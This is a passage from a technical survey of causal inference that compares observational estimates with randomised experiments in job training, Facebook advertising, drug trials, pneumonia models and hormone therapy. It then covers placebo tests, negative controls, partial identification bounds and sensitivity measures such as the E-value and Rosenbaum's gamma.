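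Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the CPS estimates were the better ones. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test by estimating the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. In the experiment this was close to zero, as it should be. With either survey, every method showed a large loss, even though several of the CPS estimates for 1978 had been about right. The test can't adjust for 1975 earnings and employment, as the main analysis does, so it may fail only because those variables are left out, or it may also fail because of something unrecorded, such as perseverance.

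An agent deciding whom to train would need to know the effects on particular kinds of men, which were harder to recover than the average. Imbens and Xu estimated effects of between −$236 and $3,817 from the experiment, depending on a man's characteristics. With the CPS men as the comparison group, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to lose from the training, although the estimated average was close to the benchmark. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, but the observational ones still ranged from −$2,877 to $5,758.

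Most later papers testing new methods on these data paired Dehejia and Wahba's trainees with the CPS, a combination that Imbens and Xu found to be unusually favourable. With LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the modern estimates are negative whichever survey the comparison group comes from. For women, many estimates based on the PSID were close to the experimental result, but they were imprecise, and a placebo test on the number of children in 1975 failed. Imbens and Xu suspect that success with the CPS gave researchers false confidence in the methods.

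### Advertising on Facebook

The small sample and ten variables may not explain these failures. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) analysed 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, using more than 5,000 features of the users and the experiments.

In a 2022 draft, Gordon and colleagues describe experiments in which Facebook randomly divided each campaign's target audience into a test group, who might see the ad, and a control group, who never did. The median experiment had over seven million users, and 77% of its test group saw the ad at least once. To imitate an advertiser who hadn't run an experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with people who didn't. They adjusted for differences between these groups by matching on propensity scores and by double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses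 machine learning for both of its models.

They measured each ad's lift, the percentage by which it raised the number of people who took some action, among those who saw it.

| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the observational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Intermediate, such as adding a product to the cart | 19% | 107 percentage points |
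| Final, such as buying it | 6% | 62 percentage points |

An error of 62 percentage points would make an ad that raises purchases by 6% appear to raise them by 68% or lower them by 56%. Double machine learning did better than matching, but neither method did well.

Samples this large leave little random error. In the draft, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental result in 75% of comparisons. It was closer to the truth than the raw difference about four times out of five, but it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of action.

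Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook holds an auction each time a user might see an ad, and the winner depends on the advertisers' bids, the quality of each ad and the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. These predictions change during the campaign. The researchers had most user features only from the Sunday before the campaign began, and the predicted chance of a response only from each user's first auction.

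Suppose someone starts shopping for a tent in the second week of an ad campaign. Her predicted chance of buying one rises, so she sees an ad and then buys the tent she would have bought anyway. In the researchers' data, she may look the same as a user who never wanted a tent and never saw the ad. Data on more users like her, or a better neural network, would not help the researchers tell the two apart.

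Facebook's system chooses ads using inputs that could be recorded, as the frail patients' score was on their charts. But the draft estimates that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and storing them all would be expensive. An analyst would also have to model how often people visit the site, since those who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Gordon and colleagues conclude that observational methods may not work for advertising until platforms log the features of each auction. They report supporting evidence from Tunuguntla (2021), who built a separate bidding system, kept the data for each bid and recovered the effect that an experiment had found.

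### Drug trials and insurance records

In medicine, the RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using three American databases of insurance claims. It selected trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders could be identified in claims data (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The team matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

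The table gives five of the results as hazard ratios, where a number below 1 favours the drug that the trial was testing.

| Trial | Condition | Result of the trial | Database before matching | Database after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
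| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching usually brought the estimate closer to the trial's result. Of the 29 trials for which the project's published figures allow this comparison, it did so in 21 and moved the estimate further away in seven. In LEADER, matching corrected most of a large exaggeration. In IMPACT, it barely reduced the error, and the database study found significant harm where the trial had found a significant benefit.

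Across all pairs, the correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy most closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team devised this classification after the project had started.

The larger 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (led by a different Wang) combines 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including most of the pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE, and 93% of the pairs concern drugs. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs with a close emulation. Wang and colleagues also divided each emulation's result by the trial's. The ratio averaged 0.97 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.03), so they found no clear overall tendency for emulations to err in one direction.

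### Good averages and bad single estimates

An average error near zero is reassuring to someone who will use many estimates and cares only about their total. It is much less useful to a doctor or software agent that must act on one estimate, because errors in the others don't cancel the error in that one.

In RCT-DUPLICATE, the logarithm of the trial's hazard ratio minus that of the database study's averaged only 0.01, but 95% of these differences could be expected to fall between −0.38 and 0.39. The database study's hazard ratio would therefore typically be between 0.68 and 1.46 times the trial's. If a trial found that a drug cut the risk by 15%, the database study could show a result between a 42% cut and a 24% increase.

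The averages in the 2026 meta-analysis also combine errors in opposite directions. The emulations' ratios were 24% lower than the trials' for blood clots and 9% lower for major cardiac events, but 20% higher for respiratory outcomes. Wang and colleagues counted a pair as in reasonable agreement if one result was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other. This range is generous (for a trial result of 0.80, it runs from 0.56 to 1.14), yet 17% of the pairs fell outside it. An older analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021), found the same pattern, with a median ratio of 0.92 but differences it classed as extreme in 43% of the comparisons.

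High correlations can also be misleading. If every database study doubled the logarithm of the true hazard ratio, the correlation between the logarithms would be perfect, but every estimate of a nonzero effect would be wrong. A correlation also depends heavily on a few trials with unusually large effects. When Wang and Schneeweiss removed one or two outlying pairs, their correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86.

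A better test is whether the two results differ by no more than their margins of error allow. If both studies were unbiased and measured the same effect, about 95% of pairs would pass. In RCT-DUPLICATE 75% passed, and in the 2026 meta-analysis 79% did. For close emulations the figures were higher, at 88% and 87%, but still below 95%.

It was also hard to tell which estimates were wrong without looking at the trial. The RCT-DUPLICATE team checked 35 control outcomes, such as pneumonia or bleeding, where they already knew roughly what effect the drug should have. Six of these checks produced the wrong result, yet five of the six corresponding emulations agreed well with their trials. The emulations of IMPACT and PARADIGM-HF, two of the worst failures, passed their checks.

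### When the two studies ask different questions

Some disagreements arise because the two studies measure different effects, not because either is wrong. In the IMPACT trial, patients had to stop their usual maintenance treatment when they joined, which can cause flare-ups for a while. The trial therefore measured the drug's effect on people who had just stopped another treatment, while the database study measured its effect in routine care, where patients don't normally start a new inhaler this way.

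Other trials differed from their emulations in timing. In three, patients received the drugs in hospital after a heart attack or similar emergency. Insurance claims don't record drugs given in hospital, so the emulations began when patients went home and missed any benefit before then. Three more trials tested drugs whose effects took time to appear. The median follow-up on these drugs was 24 to 36 months in the trials but only 4 to 18 months in the databases, because people in ordinary care stop taking their medicine sooner.

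Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, estimated how much these three features contributed. They used a measure that equals 1 when pairs of results differ no more than chance would predict. For 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs it was 1.90, and it fell to 1.003 after they accounted for the three features. Taken at face value, this leaves almost no disagreement beyond chance for confounding to explain.

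But the evidence for that conclusion is thin. Heyard and colleagues selected the three features from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Five of the six trials in which patients had to stop a treatment abruptly also tested drugs for asthma or chronic lung disease. If doctors give stronger inhalers to patients who are sicker in ways that insurance claims don't show, the resulting confounding would appear in the analysis as an effect of the abrupt stop.

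The people in the two studies can also differ. Wang and colleagues mention two emulations that used American veterans' records to study narrowed neck arteries. In these records, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and the results disagreed.

Sometimes the trial may be less accurate than the observational study. Two trials called EINSTEIN tested the same blood thinner with nearly identical designs, one in patients with clots in the leg and the other in patients with clots in the lung. Their hazard ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, both with wide margins of error, while those from the database studies were 0.75 and 0.67.

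A hospital may care more about the question the database answers, since its future patients will probably stop taking their pills as often as its past patients did. But the more that question differs from the trial's, the less the trial can confirm the database's answer.

### Analysts who already know the answer

An emulation involves many choices, such as which patients to include, which drug to compare with and how long to follow people. An analyst who knows the trial's result may, without meaning to, keep revising these choices until the emulation agrees with the trial. Emulations that disagree with the trial may also go unpublished. Nearly all the emulations in the 2026 meta-analysis came after the trial's results, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. The reported agreement may therefore be better than an agent could expect when no trial exists.

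RCT-DUPLICATE registered its protocols to limit this problem. It also predicted the results of two trials before publication, and both predictions agreed with the trials on all three of the team's measures. However, neither test was demanding. CAROLINA found almost no difference between its two drugs, and PRONOUNCE had a 95% interval so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any reasonable prediction would have agreed with it.

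Observational studies published before the corresponding trial match it less closely. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Hemkens and others of 16 such comparisons, in which the earlier studies made treatments look about 31% better at preventing death than the trials later did. Poor design may explain part of the gap, because older observational studies often didn't define when follow-up began or exactly which treatments they were comparing. Such flaws can reverse a result. When researchers used Swedish records to emulate IDEAL, a trial of dialysis timing, they got hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. Traditional analyses that counted people in the wrong group or from the wrong date gave the opposite result.

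### Cutoffs

Regression discontinuity has done well in similar tests. In *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018) collected 15 studies that compared its estimates with those from a randomised experiment at the same cutoff. They estimated an average bias of less than 0.01 standard deviations. After a statistical adjustment that pulls noisy results towards the average, the bias in each study was below 0.07 standard deviations. The unadjusted differences were more spread out.

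One likely reason is that the analyst knows how the treatment was allocated. The score that determines who gets it is in the records, whereas the Facebook researchers lacked much of the information that determined who saw an ad.

The way researchers set up such a test can also make it easier to pass. They can take an experiment in which every participant has a score, choose a cutoff such as 60, and delete the controls above it and the treated people below it. The remaining data look like they came from a program that treated everyone above the cutoff, and researchers can compare the estimate from these data with the result of the full experiment. But since nobody used the cutoff to decide who got treated, nobody had a reason to round a 59 up to 60, and no other rule took effect at the same score. Success in such a test shows that the statistical method works when its assumptions hold, but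 not how often they hold in real programs.

A single estimate can be imprecise even when the method has low bias. Most of the political science analyses that Stommes and colleagues examined could not reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.07 limit that Chaplin and colleagues reported for bias. In analyses this imprecise, chance is likely to cause larger errors than bias.

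## Why does confounding give no warning?

An agent with no experiment to compare against has to rely on the usual checks, such as test scores and confidence intervals. These compare some records with others, or with what chance would produce. A hidden confounder affects all the records in the same way, so a badly confounded estimate can pass every check.

### Test scores

Testing on held-out records cannot separate models that differ only under intervention, and it can even give the wrong model a better score. Suppose the kidney-stone records had omitted stone size. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of the patients who had it, but it would succeed in about 83% if everyone had it. On new records from the same hospitals, a model that predicts 78% for open surgery has an average squared error of 0.172, while one that predicts 83% has an error of 0.174. An engineer who keeps the model with the lower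 error will discard the correct causal answer, and will do so more reliably as the test set grows.

Tests of how well a model fits its data have the same weakness, and they were little help with the job-training estimates. According to Imbens and Xu, these tests can rule out particularly poor methods but can't distinguish among the many that fit reasonably well.

### Confidence intervals

Suppose a company offers its staff an optional but useless course before a professional exam. Motivated people pass 70% of the time and others pass 30% of the time. Nobody records motivation, but 60% of the people who take the course are motivated, compared with 40% of those who don't. People who take the course therefore pass 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of the time, and the rest pass 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% of the time. The course appears to raise the pass rate by 8 percentage points, although its true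 effect is zero.

If half of n people took the course, the standard error of this difference is about 1/√n. The table shows the 95% interval when the estimate is exactly 0.08, and how often intervals from repeated samples would include the true effect.

| People | Standard error | 95% interval | Intervals that include 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.1% |
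| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.07 to 0.09 | Practically none |

The interval allows only for chance in who ended up in the sample. If the company repeated the exercise with new staff, 95% of the intervals would include 0.08, as intended. But 0.08 is the difference between people who choose the course and people who don't, not the effect of the course. A reader of the study of 400 people would correctly leave open the possibility that the course does nothing, which a reader of the study of 40,000 would rule out.

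### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper and others published a comparison of the methods in 1997, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why the best models never reached patients. The most accurate were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

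Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other patients, because doctors considered them to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

A test score couldn't reveal the problem. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 30% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 6% will be accurate on new records from the same hospitals, because those patients also had intensive care. If a hospital then treats 6% as a low risk and sends asthmatic patients home, 30% of them will die. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs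 repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

Intensive care is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of the two. But asthma confounds the effect of admission on survival, because it affects both who gets intensive care and who would die without it. Recording each patient's care might not be enough to estimate that effect. If nearly every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, there would be almost no asthmatic patients outside it to compare them with.

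The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural networks handled asthma. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same mistaken pattern about asthma, but they could see and change its weight for asthma.

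Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It scored 0.857 on held-out patients, the best of the five methods they compared. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana's group suspects that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The model shows each variable's contribution as a graph, so a doctor can delete or redraw a dangerous one. But deleting a pattern that holds in the test records will tend to lower the test score, so an engineer who went by the score alone would put it back.

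### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. A confounded result that fits what experts already believe is harder to catch. In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. According to *Exogenous Hormone Use* (Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues, 2016), they believed this partly because younger women die of cardiovascular disease much less often than men, which suggested that women's own hormones protect them until menopause.

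Observational data seemed to show that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1997), in *Hormone replacement therapy & cardiovascular disease*, used records from the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed a large group of American nurses since 1976. They estimated that women who took oestrogen with a second hormone had 0.39 times the risk of major heart disease of women who took neither, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.78. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of several such studies, which estimated a ratio of 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) for combined therapy and 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) for oestrogen alone. Pooling studies narrows the interval, as enlarging a single study does, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

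The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined therapy or a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) after an average of 5.2 years. This interval doesn't overlap with the meta-analysis's interval for combined therapy.

The difference may not be due only to healthier women choosing to take hormones, which is the obvious explanation. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as a series of target trials, comparing women who started combined therapy with women who didn't, and got very different results from the original analysis. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up. They concluded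 that most of the remaining gap between these results and the randomized trial's could come from differences in how long women had been past menopause and how long each study followed them.

It matters when a study starts following women because the therapy seems to be most dangerous early on. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the older studies enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the risky period. Suppose 20 women in 10,000 would have a heart attack each year for five years without therapy. Suppose therapy only brings some of these heart attacks forward, so that there are 60 in the first year and 10 in each of the next four. A trial that follows women from their first pill will find three times the risk in the first year and no difference over five years. In a study that starts following women after a year on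 the pills, therapy will appear to halve the risk.

A trial in women who already had heart disease found a similar pattern. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, its hazard ratio was 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in the fourth and fifth years, and 0.99 overall. (The later figure is not a purely randomised comparison, since it leaves out women who had dropped out of the two groups by then.)

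Confounding may still have played some part, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues list it as a possible explanation. But they also report that the nurses' records and the trial agreed well on stroke, breast cancer and hip fractures. Nurses on combined therapy had 1.27 times the stroke risk of other nurses, while the trial's ratio was 1.41. If the women who chose hormones had been much healthier generally, their stroke risk should have looked too low as well. The disagreement over heart attacks has persisted. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled studies from 2000 to 2019, and the observational ones still showed a lower risk of heart attack, with a ratio of 0.79 (0.75 to 0.84). The women in the trials were older and had more illnesses, so both sets of results could be correct for the women studied.

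### Errors that acting reveals and errors that it hides

An agent can discover some errors by acting on them. If the company in the earlier example makes its course compulsory, it will expect the pass rate to rise from 50% to 54%, but the rate will stay at 50%. The company will discover this error only if it changes who takes the course. If the course remains optional, 54% of those who take it and 46% of the others will keep passing, as the company's model predicts.

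The effect also has to be big enough to notice. In the Women's Health Initiative, therapy caused about 7 extra cases of heart disease a year for every 10,000 women. A doctor with 500 patients on the therapy would see roughly one extra case every three years, on top of the four or five that would have happened anyway. Other errors are obvious once someone acts on them, but discovering them that way does too much harm. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home would learn of its mistake only after patients died.

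Some errors persist because the agent acts on them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases, and the hospital has given a drug to all of them and to nobody else. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases, and would raise it from 60% to 70% in mild ones. The log doesn't include severity.

| | Recovery rate in the log | Recovery rate if all patients were treated this way |
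|---|---|---|
| Drug | 40% | 55% |
| No drug | 60% | 45% |

An agent that learns from this log will stop using the drug. It expects 60% of patients to recover without it, but only 45% do, which is some sign that its model was wrong. But its estimate for the drug stays at 40%, because nobody is taking the drug any more. Since 45% is better than 40%, the agent will keep withholding a drug that would raise recovery to 55%. Once it has revised its estimate for untreated patients, its predictions will be accurate for every action it takes.

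This agent would return to the drug only if recovery without it fell below 40%. More generally, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries those actions and gets worse results than it expected. It has no such chance to correct an underestimate of an action it avoids. After long experience, its remaining errors will therefore mostly concern actions it doesn't take.

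Even careful doctors who send every asthmatic patient to intensive care can't learn from their own records whether all of those patients need it. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to find out is usually unethical.

### Tests that can raise an alarm

A better check is to run the same analysis on a question whose answer is already known, or to answer the original question with another method that would fail for different reasons. The table lists what we can conclude from each kind of test.

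| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo outcome, which the action can't affect | Something besides the action's effect links it to that outcome, so the analysis has left some bias in place | Any bias that also affects the placebo outcome was too small to detect there, or another bias cancelled it |
| Negative-control exposure, an action that can't affect the outcome | Something besides a causal effect links that action to the outcome | Any bias that the two actions share was too small to detect, or another bias cancelled it |
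| Known effect, which experiments have already measured | The analysis distorts that effect, or the effect is different in this setting | The analysis can recover that effect from these records |
| Second design with different assumptions | At least one design is biased, or the two measure different effects | Both are about right, or their errors happen to match |

#### Placebo outcomes and negative-control exposures

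Many observational studies had found that older people vaccinated against flu were far less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) made the same comparison among 72,527 people aged 65 and over. As a placebo test, it also compared deaths in the months before and after each flu season, when the vaccine should make little difference.

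| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

The flu vaccine seemed to work best before the flu season, when there was no flu to prevent. Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season. The pre-season estimate had a narrow confidence interval even though it was probably almost pure bias. Adjusting for patients' diagnoses didn't help, because it moved the estimates in every period further from a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

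This failure doesn't prove that the vaccine was useless, and it can't supply a corrected estimate. Dividing the flu-season figure by the earlier one gives 1.44, which would mean vaccination raised the death rate by 44%, while dividing it by the later one gives 0.76, a 24% reduction. The right correction depends on how large the bias was during the flu season, which nobody measured. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that the bias in a control generally need not match the bias in the main estimate in size or even direction.

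A negative-control exposure keeps the outcome and replaces the action. In the company example, the analyst could check whether people who chose a first-aid course were more likely to pass the professional exam. If 60% of them were motivated, compared with 40% of other staff, the first-aid course would also appear to add 8 points, strongly suggesting that motivation explains both results. But if first aid were compulsory for certain jobs, the people who took it might be no more motivated than anyone else. The test would then show no effect, even though the estimate for the exam course was still wrong.

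Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a negative control. It must test a relationship with no causal effect, and it must be open to the same biases as the main analysis. Nobody can verify the second condition from the data, and researchers seldom defend it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the main analysis's biases.

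Even with a suitable control, a placebo test can miss confounding if the sample is too small. Suppose motivation also affects a placebo outcome, but only a quarter as strongly, so the bias there is 0.02 instead of 0.08. With 400 people, the test would give a significant result about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no bias. With 40,000 people, it would do so 98% of the time, although the larger sample wouldn't remove the bias from the main estimate.

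A failed test also has several possible explanations. Penning de Vries and Groenwold note that measurement errors, missing data or how people entered the study can produce a false association without confounding. The bias may also be too small to matter for the main estimate, or may not affect it at all. For example, several of the job training estimates that failed a placebo test were about right.

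Analysts can also use many negative controls to measure how large their method's errors typically are. In one approach that Bots and colleagues describe, analysts compare an estimate with the spread of results from dozens of controls, instead of assuming that only chance could move it away from zero when there is no effect. Suppose fifty courses that can't affect the exam appear to raise the pass rate by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. An apparent gain of 8 points from another course is then unremarkable, even in a sample of 40,000. This comparison works only if the biases in the fifty controls are representative of those affecting the other course.

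#### Known effects

Placebo tests can miss errors that push every estimate towards zero. If a clerical error scrambled the list of who took which course, no course would appear to have any effect, and every placebo test would pass. Checking a course that is known to work would expose the problem.

An observational analysis that gets a known effect right can still be wrong about an unknown one. Hormone therapy was already known to prevent bone loss and the resulting fractures, and the nurses' records matched the trial on hip fractures. Yet early analyses of the same records were badly wrong about heart disease. The older studies missed a rise in heart disease risk soon after women started therapy. Fracture risk doesn't rise in this way, so fractures were a poor test of the heart disease analysis.

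#### Agreement between designs

Agreement among studies means little when they share a weakness. The hormone studies of the 1980s and 1990s largely agreed, but many of them began with women who were already taking hormone pills. Agreement among several adjustment methods also means little when they all use the same variables.

A second design is more useful if it would go wrong for a different reason. Suppose the company introduced its course in one office a year before the others and required everyone there to take it. A difference-in-differences estimate wouldn't depend on who was motivated enough to volunteer. If this comparison shows no effect, one of the designs is biased or the course helps volunteers more than other people. If it also shows a gain of 8 points, motivation can't explain both results unless it rose in that office at the same time. If the course were useless, each result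 would need a separate explanation, and the two errors would have to be about the same size.

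## What can be concluded if hidden causes are not ruled out?

An agent can run every available check without proving unconfoundedness. If it doesn't assume unconfoundedness, it can still learn something from the records, because they show one potential outcome for every case and the unobserved one can take only certain values. Partial identification uses this to confine an effect to a range. Manski (2026) reviews the approach, which he has developed since 1989, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

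### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose a hospital gave a drug to 40% of the patients with some illness, and 70% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the rest. If everyone had got the drug, the treated patients would still contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the recovery rate. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have done with the drug, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.60. The recovery rate under do(drug) is therefore between 0.28 and 0.88. By the same reasoning, the rate under do(no drug) is between 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The effect of the drug on the recovery rate is then between 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42 and 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58.

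Manski published these bounds in 1990. For a yes-or-no outcome they are:

P(Y = 1, A = a) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(a)) ≤ P(Y = 1, A = a) + P(A ≠ a)

Each range is as wide as the share of patients who did not get that treatment. With two treatments these shares add up to 1, so the range for the effect is always 1 wide. Without any records, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. The records halve the width of that range, and more records of the same kind don't narrow it further.

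The range also includes zero, because whatever the records show, each patient might have had the same outcome with or without the drug. An agent has to assume something more to learn even whether the drug helps or harms.

One possible assumption is monotonicity, which means that the drug never prevents a recovery. It rules out negative effects and leaves a range of 0 to 0.58. Another is that the doctors gave the drug to patients with better prospects, who would on average have done at least as well as the others, with or without the drug. Then the untreated patients would have recovered at a rate of at most 70% with the drug, and the treated ones at a rate of at least 50% without it, so the effect is at most 0.20. Together, the two assumptions leave a range of 0 to 0.20. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing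 credibility".

An instrument can narrow the range without either of them. Suppose the records come from two equally busy hospitals that get the same kinds of patients. The first gives the drug to 80% of its patients and the second doesn't stock it, so 40% of all patients get it. The recovery rates with and without the drug are 70% and 50%, as before. From the first hospital's records, the recovery rate under do(drug) must be between 0.56 and 0.76. From the second's, the rate under do(no drug) is 0.50. The effect must then be between 0.06 and 0.26, so the drug helps on average.

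This range covers all patients, while the Wald ratio would give an effect of 0.20 for the compliers only, here the 80% whose treatment depends on the hospital. Manski objects that researchers who report complier effects "sacrifice relevance for certitude". That is too sweeping, since the hospital considering a reserve stock needed the complier effect. However, the range is the relevant result for a decision about everyone.

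Confounded records can also add to what an experiment shows. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, invented a vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people escaped a virus, compared with 48% of the others. From the trial alone, the share of people whom the vaccine would save could be anywhere between 5% and 52%. In the same example, only 20% escape when people choose for themselves whether to be vaccinated. Therefore, at least 53 − 20 = 33% of people would escape if vaccinated but in fact fell ill. They can't have been vaccinated, so the vaccine would have saved them. A similar calculation lowers the upper limit to 41%.

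### Smoking and lung cancer

By the late 1950s, many studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers, but nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) by working out what properties such a hidden cause would need to explain the difference.

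Suppose smoking is harmless, a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, and the risk of cancer is r₁ with the gene and a lower r₀ without it. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then:

[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀] ≤ p₁/p₀

Smokers had about nine times non-smokers' risk of lung cancer, so to explain the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it, and 90% would be enough only if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer. If 12% of non-smokers had it, no share of smokers would be large enough. Nobody could name a trait with anything like this pattern.

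Other evidence pointed the same way. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes and was lower in people who had quit, which is hard to explain by a gene that people carry all their lives. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and Bareinboim and colleagues list this among the causal findings that led to new public health policies. (Tar had also caused tumours in laboratory animals, so the case didn't rest entirely on observation.)

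The argument worked because the association was large. If a drug appears to cut a risk by 15%, the same inequality rules out only hidden causes that are less than about 1.2 times as common in one group as in the other.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Cornfield's argument is the model for sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a finding.

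Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that could explain the whole finding if the hidden cause were linked equally strongly to the action and to the outcome. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), or about 17.5 for smoking. Cornfield's figure of nine is lower because it limits one link and puts no limit on the other.

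The E-value is easy to calculate because it depends only on the risk ratio, but this means that two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for a hundred characteristics and the other for none. It also covers only confounding, not other sources of bias. The nurses' records gave a risk ratio of 0.39 for hormone therapy and heart disease. The E-value is 4.6 (calculated from 1/0.39), which suggests that only strong confounding could fully explain the association. The randomised trial contradicted this result, and the discrepancy may be due to when follow-up started rather than to confounding.

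Paul Rosenbaum's gamma, written Γ, limits how far a hidden cause can shift the choice of action. Two people who are alike in their recorded variables may differ in their odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means unconfoundedness. Suppose researchers match treated patients with similar untreated ones and find 100 pairs in which exactly one patient recovered, and that it was the treated patient in 65 of them. If the treatment did nothing and Γ were 1, either patient in a pair would be equally likely to be the one who recovered, and the probability of 65 or more pairs favoring treatment would be about 0.2%. If Γ were 1.5, a hidden cause could raise the chance that the recovered patient was the treated one to 60%, and the probability of such a result could be as high as about 18%. More pairs with the same split would make the finding more robust, but a hidden cause could always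 explain it if Γ were above 65/35 ≈ 1.86.

*Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) points out that this framework models the hidden cause's influence on treatment but not its link to the outcome. The worst case is therefore a hidden cause that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, which may be unrealistic. A single Γ also can't represent a study whose outcomes have different hidden causes.

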